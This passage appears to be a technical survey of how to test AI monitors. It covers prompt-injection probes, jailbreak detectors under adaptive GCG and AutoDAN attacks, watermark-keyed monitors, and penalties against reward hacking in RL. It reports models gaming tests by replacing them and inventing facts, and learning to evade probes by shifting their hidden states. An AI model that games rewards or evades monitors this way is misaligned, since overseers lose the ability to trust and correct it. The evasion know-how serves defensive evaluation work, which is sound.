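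The usual evaluation takes its harmless examples from other moments in the same attacked runs, before the injection arrives or after the agent has moved on. In AgentDojo, injections arrive at predictable moments and usually make the tool output longer. A probe can therefore separate attacks from harmless examples using the position in the conversation and the length of the latest text. Testing on new tasks does not reveal the problem, because they have the same pattern.

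To correct for this, Kale and Vishwanath held the conversation fixed by pairing each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without an injection. In the four models they checked, 85 to 89 per cent of the pairs were identical apart from the injected text. Against clean twins, the AUROC of the seven-number classifier fell to between 0.65 and 0.75. The probes' median AUROC was 0.87 in familiar applications and 0.90 in new ones, so the probes had learned something about injections, but much less than the original scores suggested.

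The probes raised more false alarms than those AUROCs suggest. At a threshold of 0.5, they flagged a median of 80 per cent of clean twins in familiar applications. They also flagged 98 per cent of "look-alikes", in which a harmless meeting notice replaced the attacker's request but kept its formatting, and 90 per cent of plain instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

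### Training on clean twins and look-alikes

Kale and Vishwanath next added clean twins, look-alikes and other moments from clean runs to the training data as harmless examples. They also added attacks without the special formatting, so that formatting alone would not predict the label. Their linear classifier differed slightly from the original probe, and they trained it separately on the old and new data, which separates the effect of the data from that of the classifier. Each cell in the table gives the median over the six models, first for familiar applications and then for new ones. All rows but the first use a threshold of 0.5.

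| | Original probe | New classifier, usual data | New classifier, added data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC against clean twins | 0.87; 0.90 | 0.92; 0.91 | 0.98; 0.92 |
| Clean twins flagged | 80%; 70% | 59%; 39% | 17%; 6% |
| Look-alikes flagged | 98%; 94% | 95%; 81% | 11%; 10% |
| Harmless instructions flagged | 90%; 82% | 81%; 58% | 33%; 15% |
| Attacks without formatting flagged | 98%; 95% | 97%; 89% | 96%; 58% |

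The harmless examples have to match the attacks closely. In a separate comparison for familiar applications, adding clean twins reduced the share of twins flagged from 57 to 22 per cent, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions in the conversation reduced it only to 45 per cent. The improvement on look-alikes also depended on their format. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two other attack formats, the improved probe flagged 49 per cent of them in familiar applications.

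Much of this difference is hard to see at a strict threshold. In familiar applications, a threshold of 0.5 would send about 315,000 of every million tool outputs to the second check with the original probe and 74,000 with the improved one. At one second per check, these would take 88 hours and 21 hours. When the thresholds were set to flag 1 per cent of ordinary tool outputs from the training applications, both probes sent about 20,000 of every million. At those thresholds, the improved probe caught 95 per cent of the attacks that had fooled the agent and the original caught 79 per cent, but the new classifier with the usual data caught 91 per cent.

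In new applications, the original probe could outperform the improved one when the threshold was set on each application's own traffic. It caught 87 per cent of successful attacks, compared with 74 per cent for the improved probe, at a similar false-alarm rate. Most clean twins scored below this strict threshold, and most successful attacks scored above it. An operator who can set a strict threshold on local traffic therefore gains less from the added data than one who uses a vendor's default threshold.

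With the added data and a threshold set on the new application's traffic, a filter based on word counts in the latest tool output caught 87 per cent of successful attacks. With a threshold carried over from the training applications, it caught only 38 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the improved probe. In this experiment, hidden states helped more with keeping a threshold effective in a new application than with recognising the attacks.

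All of these results come from one simulated benchmark, AgentDojo. It reuses the same attacker account within each application, such as one bank account number, so a probe could learn to recognise that account in applications it has already seen. Neither problem weakens the finding that seven numbers were enough to pass the original test.

### What a buyer should ask for

A company that wants to buy a monitor for its hiring system can turn these findings into requests to the vendor:

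- Train a classifier on nothing but each application's length, number of pages and time of arrival. If its AUROC is close to the monitor's, the test doesn't show that the monitor detects manipulation.
- Remove the planted instruction from each manipulated application and score the rest again. The monitor should flag few of these clean twins at the threshold the company will use.
- Replace the instruction with a harmless sentence in the same place and format. This shows whether the monitor reacts to the format.
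- Include honest applications with suspicious content, such as a security researcher's list of papers on prompt injection, and take them from a source that the vendor did not use for training.
- Set the threshold on the company's own checked applications, then count false alarms on a separate set.
- Report the TPR at that threshold for attacks that actually changed an applicant's score, along with the number of such attacks.

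The number of successful attacks matters because they can be scarce even in a large experiment. Kale and Vishwanath had between 48 and 163 successful attacks per model in familiar applications. For one model, the improved probe caught 92 per cent of them, but the 95 per cent confidence interval was 59 to 100 per cent.

The word-count comparison recommended for embedding classifiers is worth requesting here too. If word counts work as well as hidden states, the company may not need access to the hidden states.

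### Long inputs and the Gemini probes

Test inputs should be as long as real ones. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on attacks placed among large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

A common design averages the scores of all tokens, which worked on short prompts but failed almost completely on long ones. Suppose a probe gives 10 to each of 100 hostile tokens and −1 to every other token, and raises an alarm when the average is above 0. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is (100 × 10 − 900)/1,000 = 0.1, which raises the alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, so the probe misses the hostile tokens.

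Taking the highest score instead of the average prevents this dilution, but it makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would raise a false alarm about 0.1 per cent of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59 per cent of the time.

Kramár and colleagues tried several designs between these extremes. The one they selected looks at windows of ten tokens and calculates a weighted average in each:

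window score = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₁₀v₁₀) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + a₁₀)

Here v is a token's score and a is its learned weight. The probe then takes the highest window score in the prompt. A short attack can still stand out, but a single stray token usually has less influence than if it were scored alone.

They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs. The table compares the main options. The last row shows Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to classify each request.

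| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weights over the whole prompt) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Highest token scores (MultiMax) | 15.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.8% |
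| Highest window score (selected) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 9.7% | 4.8% | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe but made training 22 times as expensive. The selected design and AlphaEvolve's performed nearly as well without any long training prompts, and Kramár and colleagues could not show that either of the two was better. They report that this work informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini.

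Other changes in the input remained difficult. The selected probe missed 26 per cent of attacks spread over several turns and 42 per cent of attacks that a language model had rewritten as stories. Flash missed 14 per cent of the multi-turn attacks and 21 per cent of the rewritten ones.

The overall ranking depends on how heavily each type of error is weighted. The selected probe's published weighted error was 2.64 per cent, compared with 2.04 for Flash and 6.18 for the averaging linear probe. Those figures match the published error rates only if missed attacks have a weight of 2, not the 5 that Kramár and colleagues state. With a weight of 5, the errors would be about 4.2, 3.1 and 12.3 per cent respectively, and the selected probe would be further behind Flash.

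### Sending doubtful cases to a costlier model

The selected probe's false alarm rate of 0.7 per cent on short ordinary prompts would still mean about 7,000 false alarms per million requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined a probe with a language model. The probe passes requests that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper threshold and sends the rest to the language model. The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, so the total cost depends almost entirely on how many requests the language model has to check.

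A simpler version sends every alarm to the second model. In the example of a million requests with 100 attacks, a first stage with a TPR of 95 per cent and an FPR of 5 per cent sends on 50,090 requests. If the second stage catches 90 per cent of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless requests, about 86 attacks and 500 false alarms remain. Roughly one alarm in seven is then real, compared with one in 527 after the first stage alone. This assumes that the second model is no more likely to be wrong about requests that the first stage got wrong, which is optimistic when both react to the same alarming words.

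Kramár and colleagues used Flash as the second stage and got a lower weighted error than with either monitor alone, while sending only about 8 per cent of requests to Flash. They also report beating Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. That figure must come from a different setting or from sending Flash shorter requests, since checking 8 per cent of requests would cost about a twelfth as much as checking all of them if the requests were of average length. The combination can beat Flash because the probe is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. But most of the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the saving than for better accuracy.

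Combinations that used Flash as the second model had a lower error at every cost than those that used the larger, more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the calculation left out the cost of the text Pro generates while reasoning. Kramár and colleagues also say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

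## Testing a monitor against an attacker who knows it

Most of the detection rates reported so far are for static attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that strong adaptive attacks got past most of the defences they examined, though they still consider detectors a useful but limited layer. A builder therefore needs to know how well a monitor detects attacks once attackers adapt, and the measured rate depends heavily on how hard the test attacker tried.

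### What a sound test reports

A reader can interpret an adaptive test only if the evaluator reports the following:

- The threshold, which the evaluator sets on harmless cases before the attack begins and then leaves alone.
- What the attacker knows about the model and, separately, about the monitor, including whether they see its score or verdict.
- The attacker's budget: how many attempts they get, how much computing they can use and how much of the input they may change.
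- Two outcomes for every attempt: whether it worked on the system, and whether the monitor flagged it.
- The number of attempts under each condition.
- Who designed the attack, and whether they would have preferred it to fail.

The threat statement for the hiring system answers some of these points. The application-writing service sees something like verdicts and can experiment with 500 clients' applications, while a former employee of the vendor may know everything. If the monitor withstands a competent attack that uses the employee's knowledge, the service should do no better. If the monitor fails, the company still has to test it against an attacker with only the service's access and knowledge, because the failure doesn't show how much a less informed attacker could achieve.

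### The same monitor under weak and strong attacks

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) tested one jailbreak monitor against attacks of very different strength. The monitor is a small classifier that reads a prompt token by token, using the list of numbers that the language model Mamba-130M assigns to each token. It updates a running state at every token and raises an alarm when its score is above 0.

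The design aims at a mathematical proof that small changes cannot alter the verdict. In the simplest version, the state after token t is

xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ

where uₜ is the token's list of numbers, and A and B are tables of learned weights. Suppose an attacker can shift every number in every uₜ by at most δ. The state can then land anywhere within a range, and the half-width r of that range satisfies

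rₜ ≤ a × rₜ₋₁ + δ × b

where a and b are the largest row totals in A and B, ignoring minus signs. If a is 0.5 and δ × b is 0.1, the limit on r is 0.1, then 0.15, then 0.175, and it never exceeds 0.2. If a is 1.1, the limit is 0.1, 0.21 and 0.33, and it keeps growing. Keeping a below 1, which is called contraction, therefore makes a proof possible for long prompts. The proof succeeds for a given text if every score within the range falls on the correct side of the threshold.

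Thapliyal first tried this on a small classifier of toxic online comments. At a δ of 0.0001, which is less than a typical typing error moves a word, the proof succeeded for 59 per cent of the correctly classified comments with a held below 1, and for 41 per cent without that constraint. At 0.001, which is about the distance between the closest synonyms, it succeeded for 26 per cent with the constraint and 0.3 per cent without it. The proof covers only this small linear model and doesn't apply to the jailbreak monitor's additional steps.

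The evidence for the jailbreak monitor therefore comes from attacks. It caught every static attack in six families. In the weaker adaptive test, an attacker could make only small shifts to the numbers that represent the prompt. These shifts lowered the average score of 20 prompts only from 3.681 to 3.675, and the monitor still caught all 20. An evaluator who stopped there might have called the monitor robust, but Thapliyal also tested attacks that changed the text itself. An attacker who saw only the scores got 28 of 30 direct harmful requests past the monitor, and one with full access got all 30 past.

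Neither of the stronger attacks worked on requests wrapped in a jailbreak template. Thapliyal attributes this to such prompts spreading the harmful signal over many positions. Both attacks also stopped after ten steps, which leaves more of a long prompt unchanged than of a short one, so allowing more steps might give a different result.

At a threshold of 0, the monitor flagged 56 per cent of harmless prompts on sensitive subjects. At 2.46, it flagged only 1 per cent of them and still caught 99 per cent of static attacks, so most operators would prefer the higher threshold. But an attacker would then have to lower a typical direct request's score by only about 1.2 to evade the monitor, instead of 3.7. The adaptive tests seem likely to have used the default threshold of 0. If so, the monitor would probably do worse at 2.46 than it did in those tests.

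### Counting attacks that both succeed and escape

Getting past a monitor is useless to an attacker if the altered request no longer works on the model. Thapliyal's test measured only whether the score fell below the threshold. The evasion success rate (eASR) measures both, and Zhang and colleagues calculate it as

eASR = ASR × (1 − TPR)

where ASR is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed against the model. If half of all attempts succeed and the monitor flags 80 per cent of them, the eASR is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

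The TPR alone can make a monitor look worse or better than it is. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, MTK, the monitor that ranks a prompt's nearest neighbours at each layer, flagged only 29 per cent of attempts. But only 21 per cent of attempts succeeded against the model, so the eASR was 0.15. In other tests MTK flagged every attempt, which proves little because none of them would have succeeded anyway.

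Multiplying is valid if the TPR is measured only on successful attempts, or if the monitor is equally likely to flag successes and failures. Otherwise, the evaluator should count the attempts that both succeeded and escaped detection.

Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, give enough detail to see the difference. BASIS detects prompt injections from a model's attention weights, which set how much each earlier token counts when the model computes the current one. A model has many sets of these weights, called heads. For each head, BASIS takes the weights at the end of the prompt and calculates

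ρ = attention to the operator's instructions / (attention to the instructions + attention to the outside content)

One probe uses these ratios to estimate whether the content contains an injection, and a second "breach" probe estimates whether the model would obey it. BASIS rejects the prompt only if both estimates exceed their thresholds, so the system can still complete its task when the model would have ignored the injection.

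This avoids many needless rejections. On a sentiment classification task, the model Qwen3-8B resisted 322 of 500 static injections even with the weakest instructions. The injection probe alone would have rejected all 322, while the full system rejected 12 per cent of them.

Qin and colleagues then gave attackers access to the probes' scores. They tested two automated attacks, GCG and AutoDAN, against one probe at a time. The model and task were the same as before, but the instructions were somewhat stronger.

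| Attack | Attempts | Succeeded against the model | Succeeded and flagged | Succeeded and escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static mixture | 500 | 50 | 47 | 3 |
| GCG aimed at the breach probe | 50 | 45 | 33 | 12 |
| AutoDAN aimed at the breach probe | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| GCG aimed at the injection probe | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| AutoDAN aimed at the injection probe | 50 | 49 | 49 | 0 |

In the worst case, 12 of 50 attempts succeeded and escaped detection, so the eASR was 24 per cent. The formula gives the same result when the TPR is calculated over successful attempts only: 0.90 × (1 − 33/45) = 0.24. BASIS also flagged two of the five failed attempts, so its TPR over all attempts was 35/50, or 70 per cent. Using that TPR in the formula gives an incorrect eASR of 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.27.

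The eASR was 40 times the 0.6 per cent for static attacks. The larger cause, which the monitor's figures alone would not show, was that the model followed the injections nine times as often. The monitor also missed 27 per cent of the successful injections, up from 6 per cent.

The only attack that got through was aimed at the breach probe, the part of BASIS that prevents needless rejections. BASIS rejects only when both estimates are high, so an attacker needs to lower just one. An operator might therefore use the breach probe for harmless tasks such as summarising and rely on the injection probe alone before a payment. But these results come from one model, one task and one set of instructions, and 50 attempts without an escape are still compatible with an escape rate as high as about 6 per cent.

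Published papers define "attack success rate" differently. In Thapliyal's paper, it is the share of attacks that got past the monitor, regardless of what the model would have done. In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) measure it with the monitor running, which in effect gives the eASR directly. Their monitor finds the passages that most influenced an agent's action, and a language model then checks those passages against written rules. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the monitor reduced the success rate of two standard attacks from 22 per cent to 1 per cent and 0 per cent. Those attacks were static, so the figures are not comparable with the 24 per cent for BASIS.

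### Five monitors compared

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest of these adaptive comparisons, testing MTK and four older monitors. The attacker knew everything about the model and the monitor, and used a version of GCG adapted to each monitor. They set the thresholds to target an FPR of 5 per cent. The static TPR in the table is for ordinary GCG attacks on Llama 2.

| Monitor | Static TPR, Llama 2 | Adaptive TPR, Llama 2 | ASR, Llama 2 | eASR, Llama 2 | eASR, Vicuna |
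|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| SaP | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| HSF | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| GradSafe | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| MTK | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For HiddenDetect on Llama 2, the calculation is 0.81 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.78. For MTK, it is 0.72 × (1 − 0.76) = 0.17. On Vicuna, the four older monitors caught 0 per cent of the adapted attacks after rounding, while MTK caught 85 per cent.

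The test set had 500 attack prompts for each monitor, which suggests that the TPR covers failed attempts as well as successful ones. If so, the multiplication is only approximate, but MTK still leads without it. On Llama 2, MTK missed 24 per cent of attempts, so at most 24 per cent both succeeded and escaped detection. With HSF, the best of the other four monitors on that model, 67 per cent of attempts succeeded and 72 per cent escaped detection, so at least 39 per cent did both.

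The abstract of the MTK paper reports a TPR of 85 per cent under adaptive attacks, but that is the result for Vicuna, and the TPR on Llama 2 was lower, at 76 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also report an average of 85 per cent on Llama 2 across 27 tests, covering three versions of the attack at nine settings each. In seven of the tests, the attack succeeded against the model at most 5 per cent of the time and MTK flagged everything. Without those seven, the average is 80 per cent. The highest eASR in the 27 tests was 0.19, slightly above the 0.17 in the main comparison. It came from a version of the attack that Zhang and colleagues left out of that comparison because it aims less directly at what MTK measures.

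Each of the 27 tests may also have used few attacks. For two of the three versions, 17 of the 18 TPRs are multiples of 1/21 after rounding, such as 0.71, 0.76, 0.81 and 0.95. This would be unlikely if each test had used hundreds of attacks. If a TPR of 0.76 means that the monitor detected 16 of 21 attacks, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 53 to 92 per cent.

A more serious limitation is that MTK's designers also designed the attack on it. They could aim their attacks on the other four monitors directly at the quantities those monitors measure. MTK's ranks change in jumps, so the attack on MTK had to target a substitute for the ranks. That attack may have been weaker as a result, which could explain some of the gap in the table. Zhang and colleagues accept that future attacks could overturn their assumption that jailbreaks always follow unusual paths through the layers.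 An attack by a group that would gain from breaking MTK would be much better evidence of how well it resists attack.

The comparison is still strong evidence against the older monitors, because a successful attack exposes a weakness no matter who designed it. An operator using HiddenDetect or SaP can infer almost nothing from the static TPRs of 83 and 73 per cent about how well the monitor would detect an attacker with full knowledge of it.

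### A secret the attacker lacks

An attacker who has a copy of the monitor can practise on it in private and send only the inputs that worked. Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, point out that the provider never sees this practice and so cannot learn from it. Their solution is to make the monitor depend on a secret key:

1. The key generates a random direction w in the space of hidden states for each layer that the monitor will read.
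2. The provider retrains the model so that its hidden states turn towards w when an answer breaks the provider's rules and away from w otherwise. The training also penalises changes in the model's output, so that its answers stay close to the original ones.
3. As the model answers, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity between each token's hidden states and w, and adds the results over the chosen layers. It then averages these sums over the answer, with more weight on later tokens, and raises an alarm if the average passes a threshold.

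The weights rise evenly from the first token to the last. If an answer has four tokens with similarities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4, the score is (1 × 0 + 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4)/10 = 0.27, compared with 0.20 for a plain average. This weighting suits answers that start out harmless and become more explicit.

An attacker who knows the method can build a practice monitor with their own key. But two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. In 4,000 dimensions, the cosine between them is typically about 1/√4,000, or 0.016. An input tuned to avoid the practice monitor's direction is therefore not tuned to avoid the real monitor's.

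At an FPR of 1 per cent, attackers who practised in this way got past each keyless monitor at least 79 per cent of the time. Activation watermarking reduced that rate by more than half. The keyless monitors included two language models trained to classify unsafe text and a probe trained on the same data and layers as the watermark. The probe makes the comparison more informative, although the watermark differs from it both in having a key and in retraining the model.

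The watermark still misses many attacks. Against four families of static attacks, it missed between 34 and 68 per cent of the harmful answers at the same FPR, depending on the family. It had the lowest miss rate of the four monitors on three of the families. On the other, it missed 46 per cent, while the ordinary probe missed 33 per cent.

The static and adaptive figures are hard to reconcile. The static version of AutoDAN escaped the watermark 68 per cent of the time, while the adaptive escape rate was reported as more than halved, which puts it below 50 per cent. An attacker who knows the method can always fall back on the static attack, so the adaptive rate should be at least as high as the static one. The two figures probably come from different prompts or a different calculation. The comparison between monitors is safer to rely on than the absolute rates.

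The same technique can identify which rule an answer has broken if the provider assigns a separate direction to each rule. In a test with 20 invented secrets that the model had memorised, the monitor was right 80 per cent of the time about which secret an answer had disclosed, compared with 5 per cent for guessing.

All of this assumes that the key stays secret and that the attacker never learns whether the monitor raised an alarm. Aremu and colleagues exclude attackers who can query the monitor. Their assumption is reasonable when alarms go to a reviewer and the user sees no change. It fails when an alarm blocks the answer, because the block reveals the alarm to the attacker. An operator whose monitor has to stop a payment therefore gets less protection from the key than one who investigates misuse afterwards. A provider whose key leaks would need to retrain the model with a new key. A company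 that rents its model cannot use the method unless the provider offers it.

### Signals that are hard to optimise against

Attackers with full access often rely on gradients, but they can't get useful ones from a monitor whose score changes in jumps, as MTK's does. This protects the monitor only if attackers can't find a good substitute for the score that does have useful gradients, or search without gradients.

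Thapliyal's results suggest that withholding gradients may achieve little by itself, since the attacker who saw only scores got 28 of 30 requests past the monitor, nearly as many as the attacker with full access. MTK may resist such an attacker for a better reason, such as the number of neighbours a prompt would have to imitate at different layers. To find out, an evaluator could give the attacker MTK's anomaly score after each attempt and see whether the eASR stays below 0.2.

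### Limits on repeated attempts

A low eASR per attempt is little comfort if attempts are free. If each attempt succeeds and escapes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With MTK's eASR of 0.17 on Llama 2, the chance is about 43 per cent after three attempts and 84 per cent after ten.

Closing an account at its first alarm limits how much an attacker gains from repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 17 per cent chance of succeeding unnoticed and a 76 per cent chance of raising an alarm, and otherwise fails without an alarm. An attacker who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds or raises an alarm will succeed with probability 0.17/(0.17 + 0.76), or about 18 per cent, which is the highest chance a single account can give them.

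This limit works only if new accounts are hard to open. With ten accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 87 per cent. The application-writing service has 500 clients, so a limit per applicant would hardly affect it unless the hiring company could recognise that the applications came from the same source.

The rule would also punish honest users. The threshold used for these figures gives an FPR of 5 per cent, so if errors are independent, someone who makes 20 harmless requests has a 64 per cent chance of losing their account. The operator would need either a much stricter threshold, which would let more attacks through, or a human review before closing an account. Limits on requests also don't affect attackers who practise on their own copy of the monitor.

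## Testing a monitor under training pressure

Limiting attempts can protect a monitor from an outside attacker, but not from the training of the model it monitors. In the main experiment below, a training program scored 102,400 answers in each run and adjusted the model after every 256.

### How a penalty can favour evasion

Reinforcement learning makes better-rewarded answers more likely, so if the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to collect the reward without doing the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. An obvious countermeasure is to run a monitor on every answer and subtract a penalty from the reward when the monitor flags the answer.

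Suppose a model gets a reward of 0.5 for a program that runs and another 3 if the program passes its tests. The model learns to replace the tests with its own, and each alarm from the monitor subtracts 3 from the reward. On a hard problem, it writes four programs that run. Two fail the original tests, and two replace the tests, but the monitor flags only one of those. The flagged program and the two that fail each get 0.5, while the one the monitor misses gets 3.5.

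Both experiments below used a training method called GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average reward for the same problem. The average here is 1.25. The missed cheat earned 2.25 more than that, so training makes it more likely. The other three answers each earned 0.75 less, so training discourages an honest failure as strongly as a flagged cheat. A correct program would also have earned 3.5, but on a hard problem the model may not write one.

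### Three tasks with loopholes

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested such penalties on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They trained it without a chain of thought on three tasks, and in each it learned to exploit a loophole although nobody had prompted or trained it to cheat.

- Programming: the rewards are those in the example above, and the model can replace the tests.
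- Medical advice: an answer earns 1 if it agrees with a physician's, and 0.5 if it is wrong but agrees with the patient's own suggestion. Half of the patients suggest a wrong diagnosis.
- Biographies: the reward combines the number of facts, the share that are correct and the quality of the writing. The number of facts counts double, so inventing facts can pay.

Most of the experiments used the programming task. Wong and colleagues ran each set-up ten times, each with a different seed (a number that fixes a run's random choices, mainly the order of the problems). They counted a run as reward hacking if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones, or if the model's answers became nearly useless.

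The researchers tested two monitors. The first was a probe, similar to those Kramár and colleagues developed for Gemini, that was trained on examples of deception unrelated to the loophole. The second was a judge, a much larger language model that rated each answer for reward hacking from 0 to 10. Its instructions described reward hacking in general but not this loophole.

Both thresholds were set to target a false positive rate (FPR) of 5 per cent. On a fixed set of programming answers, the probe caught 51 per cent of the cheats with an FPR of about 10 per cent, and the judge caught 67 per cent with an FPR of 3.5 per cent.

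All ten runs reward hacked without a monitor, and most still did with a penalty from either monitor. The model also learned little about programming. It solved slightly more problems after training with the judge than before training, and slightly fewer after training with the probe. In both cases it did far worse than a model trained without the loophole.

### Two ways past a probe

Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can learn to evade a probe. In semantic evasion, the model writes the kinds of cheating answers that the probe already missed before training. In representation evasion, training changes the model's hidden states so that the same text gets a lower score than it would have before training.

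To separate the two, they run each answer through both the original model and the trained one, and calculate

representation drift = probe score in the trained model − probe score in the original model

Suppose the first cheats score 0.8. Later in training, the model writes a different cheat that scores 0.4 in the original model and 0.1 in the trained one. The fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is semantic evasion, and the further fall from 0.4 to 0.1, a drift of −0.3, is representation evasion.

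In every run with a probe penalty, semantic evasion came before representation evasion, which began only after cheating had become the model's main behaviour. The average drift was −0.24 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.37 to −0.12). An evaluator who tested only the finished model would see both effects together and might attribute the failure to the hidden states, when it began with the probe's existing errors.

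The training program had no access to the probe's gradients. It received only a reward, which fell by a fixed amount after each alarm. Earlier work by Taufeeque and colleagues had suggested that such a penalty would not cause representation evasion, but here it did. Hiding a probe's inner workings from the training program is therefore not enough to protect the probe.

The drift was concentrated near layer 22 of 36, the layer that the probe read. Probes trained on the same data showed some drift at layer 18, none at layer 9, and a slight rise in scores at layers 27 and 35. A developer could therefore train a second probe at a distant layer, leave it out of the reward, and check whether its scores diverge from the first probe's. This would be a poor check for semantic evasion, because two probes trained on the same examples are likely to miss some of the same cheats.

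### Why random errors do less harm

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors with random errors by flipping a random share of the correct labels, which gave accuracies of 90, 70 and 50 per cent. The simulated monitors with 90 and 70 per cent accuracy matched or beat the real ones, both at preventing reward hacking and at letting the model learn the task. Before training, the real probe was 76 per cent accurate and the judge 86 per cent, so accuracy alone cannot explain the difference.

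The rewards help to explain why the 90 per cent monitor worked. When reward hacking took hold, honest attempts succeeded about 35 per cent of the time. The average rewards are then

cheating: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

trying: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

Trying earns more reward, so training favours it. The second line assumes that every honest program runs and that the monitor wrongly penalises a tenth of all honest attempts, including those that fail. If the monitor penalised only a tenth of the correct attempts, trying would earn about 1.45, and training would favour it more strongly.

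The same calculation does not explain the result for the monitor with 70 per cent accuracy. Cheating would have an expected reward of 3.5 − 0.7 × 3 = 1.4, and trying only 0.5 + 1.05 − 0.9 = 0.65. Under these assumptions, trying has the higher expected reward only if the monitor's accuracy is above 82.5 per cent.

A more general advantage of random errors is that the model cannot learn to exploit them. Suppose a real monitor catches 95 per cent of a common version of a cheat but only 10 per cent of a rare version. If the rare version makes up 6 per cent of all cheats, the monitor's overall TPR is about 90 per cent. On average, the common version earns 3.5 − 0.95 × 3 = 0.65 and the rare one earns 3.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 3.2. Training therefore makes the rare version more common, and the TPR falls towards 10 per cent. A monitor with random errors flags both versions equally often, so the model gains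 nothing by switching between them.

The simulated monitors start from the correct labels, so nobody can build them for real use. But developers can look for patterns in a real monitor's errors by measuring its TPR separately for each known version of a cheat. If the monitor will affect the reward, the lowest TPR probably matters more than the average.

Tests on fixed examples also failed to predict which judges would stay accurate during training. Four language models were 85 to 92 per cent accurate as judges before training, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during it. The trained model solved 19.4 per cent of the test problems when GLM 5.1 was the judge, and 12.7 per cent with the original judge, Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving its score helped Qwen3 but made GLM 5.1 worse.

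A second judge may not provide an independent check. In three of the runs, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 43 per cent during training. Wong and colleagues gave the same answers to three judges that were not used in the training, and those judges' accuracy fell by 30 to 34 per cent. The confidence intervals are wide, but all exclude zero.

### Probes trained on the exact loophole

The original probe was trained on general examples of deception. To see whether more relevant examples would help, Wong and colleagues trained another probe on answers from three runs in which the model had learned to replace the tests. On fixed examples, the new probe's AUROC was 0.98, compared with 0.84 for the original.

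They then repeated those three runs with the same seeds, using the new probe for the penalty. None of the runs reward hacked, and the drift was 0.0. With seven new seeds, the probe still suppressed reward hacking, but the model's hidden states moved away from what the probe detected. The drift was −0.32, at least as large as with the original probe.

The result is less useful in practice because a new seed, which mostly just changes the order of the problems, was enough to bring back the drift. To avoid this, a developer would have to complete several training runs, collect the cheats and then repeat the same runs with the probe. Wong and colleagues consider this too expensive for most large training runs.

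Drift matters even when no reward hacking occurs, as in another run that used the original probe with a lower threshold. At first, the probe flagged about 60 per cent of answers, all of them false alarms. By the end of training, it flagged almost nothing, and the drift had reached −0.2. A developer could easily conclude that the monitor had become more accurate.

Wong and colleagues tested the probe on stored examples of reward hacking before and after this run, and its true positive rate had fallen from 89 to 48 per cent. The change was not visible in the model's answers. A developer can check for it by regularly running a set of labelled cheats through the current model during training and measuring how many the probe detects.

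### How strongly the monitor should affect the reward

A weak penalty leaves cheating profitable even when the monitor catches it, while a strong one can make avoiding alarms more important than doing the task. Wong and colleagues measured this balance over the first 20 steps of training, before reward hacking began:

monitor dominance = average of (size of the penalty / rest of the reward)

Higher dominance was associated with less reward hacking (correlation −0.65). For probes, it was also weakly associated with more representation evasion (correlation −0.24). When penalties were light or rare, the model reward hacked and incurred the penalties.

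The strongest version set the penalty in proportion to the probe's score, up to a maximum of 6. Four of its ten runs ended up producing useless answers. For example, an honest program that fails its tests earns 0.5 before the penalty. With a probe score of 0.3, it earns 0.5 − 0.3 × 6 = −1.3, while an empty answer with a score of 0 earns 0. Training can therefore favour empty answers when most answers carry a penalty.

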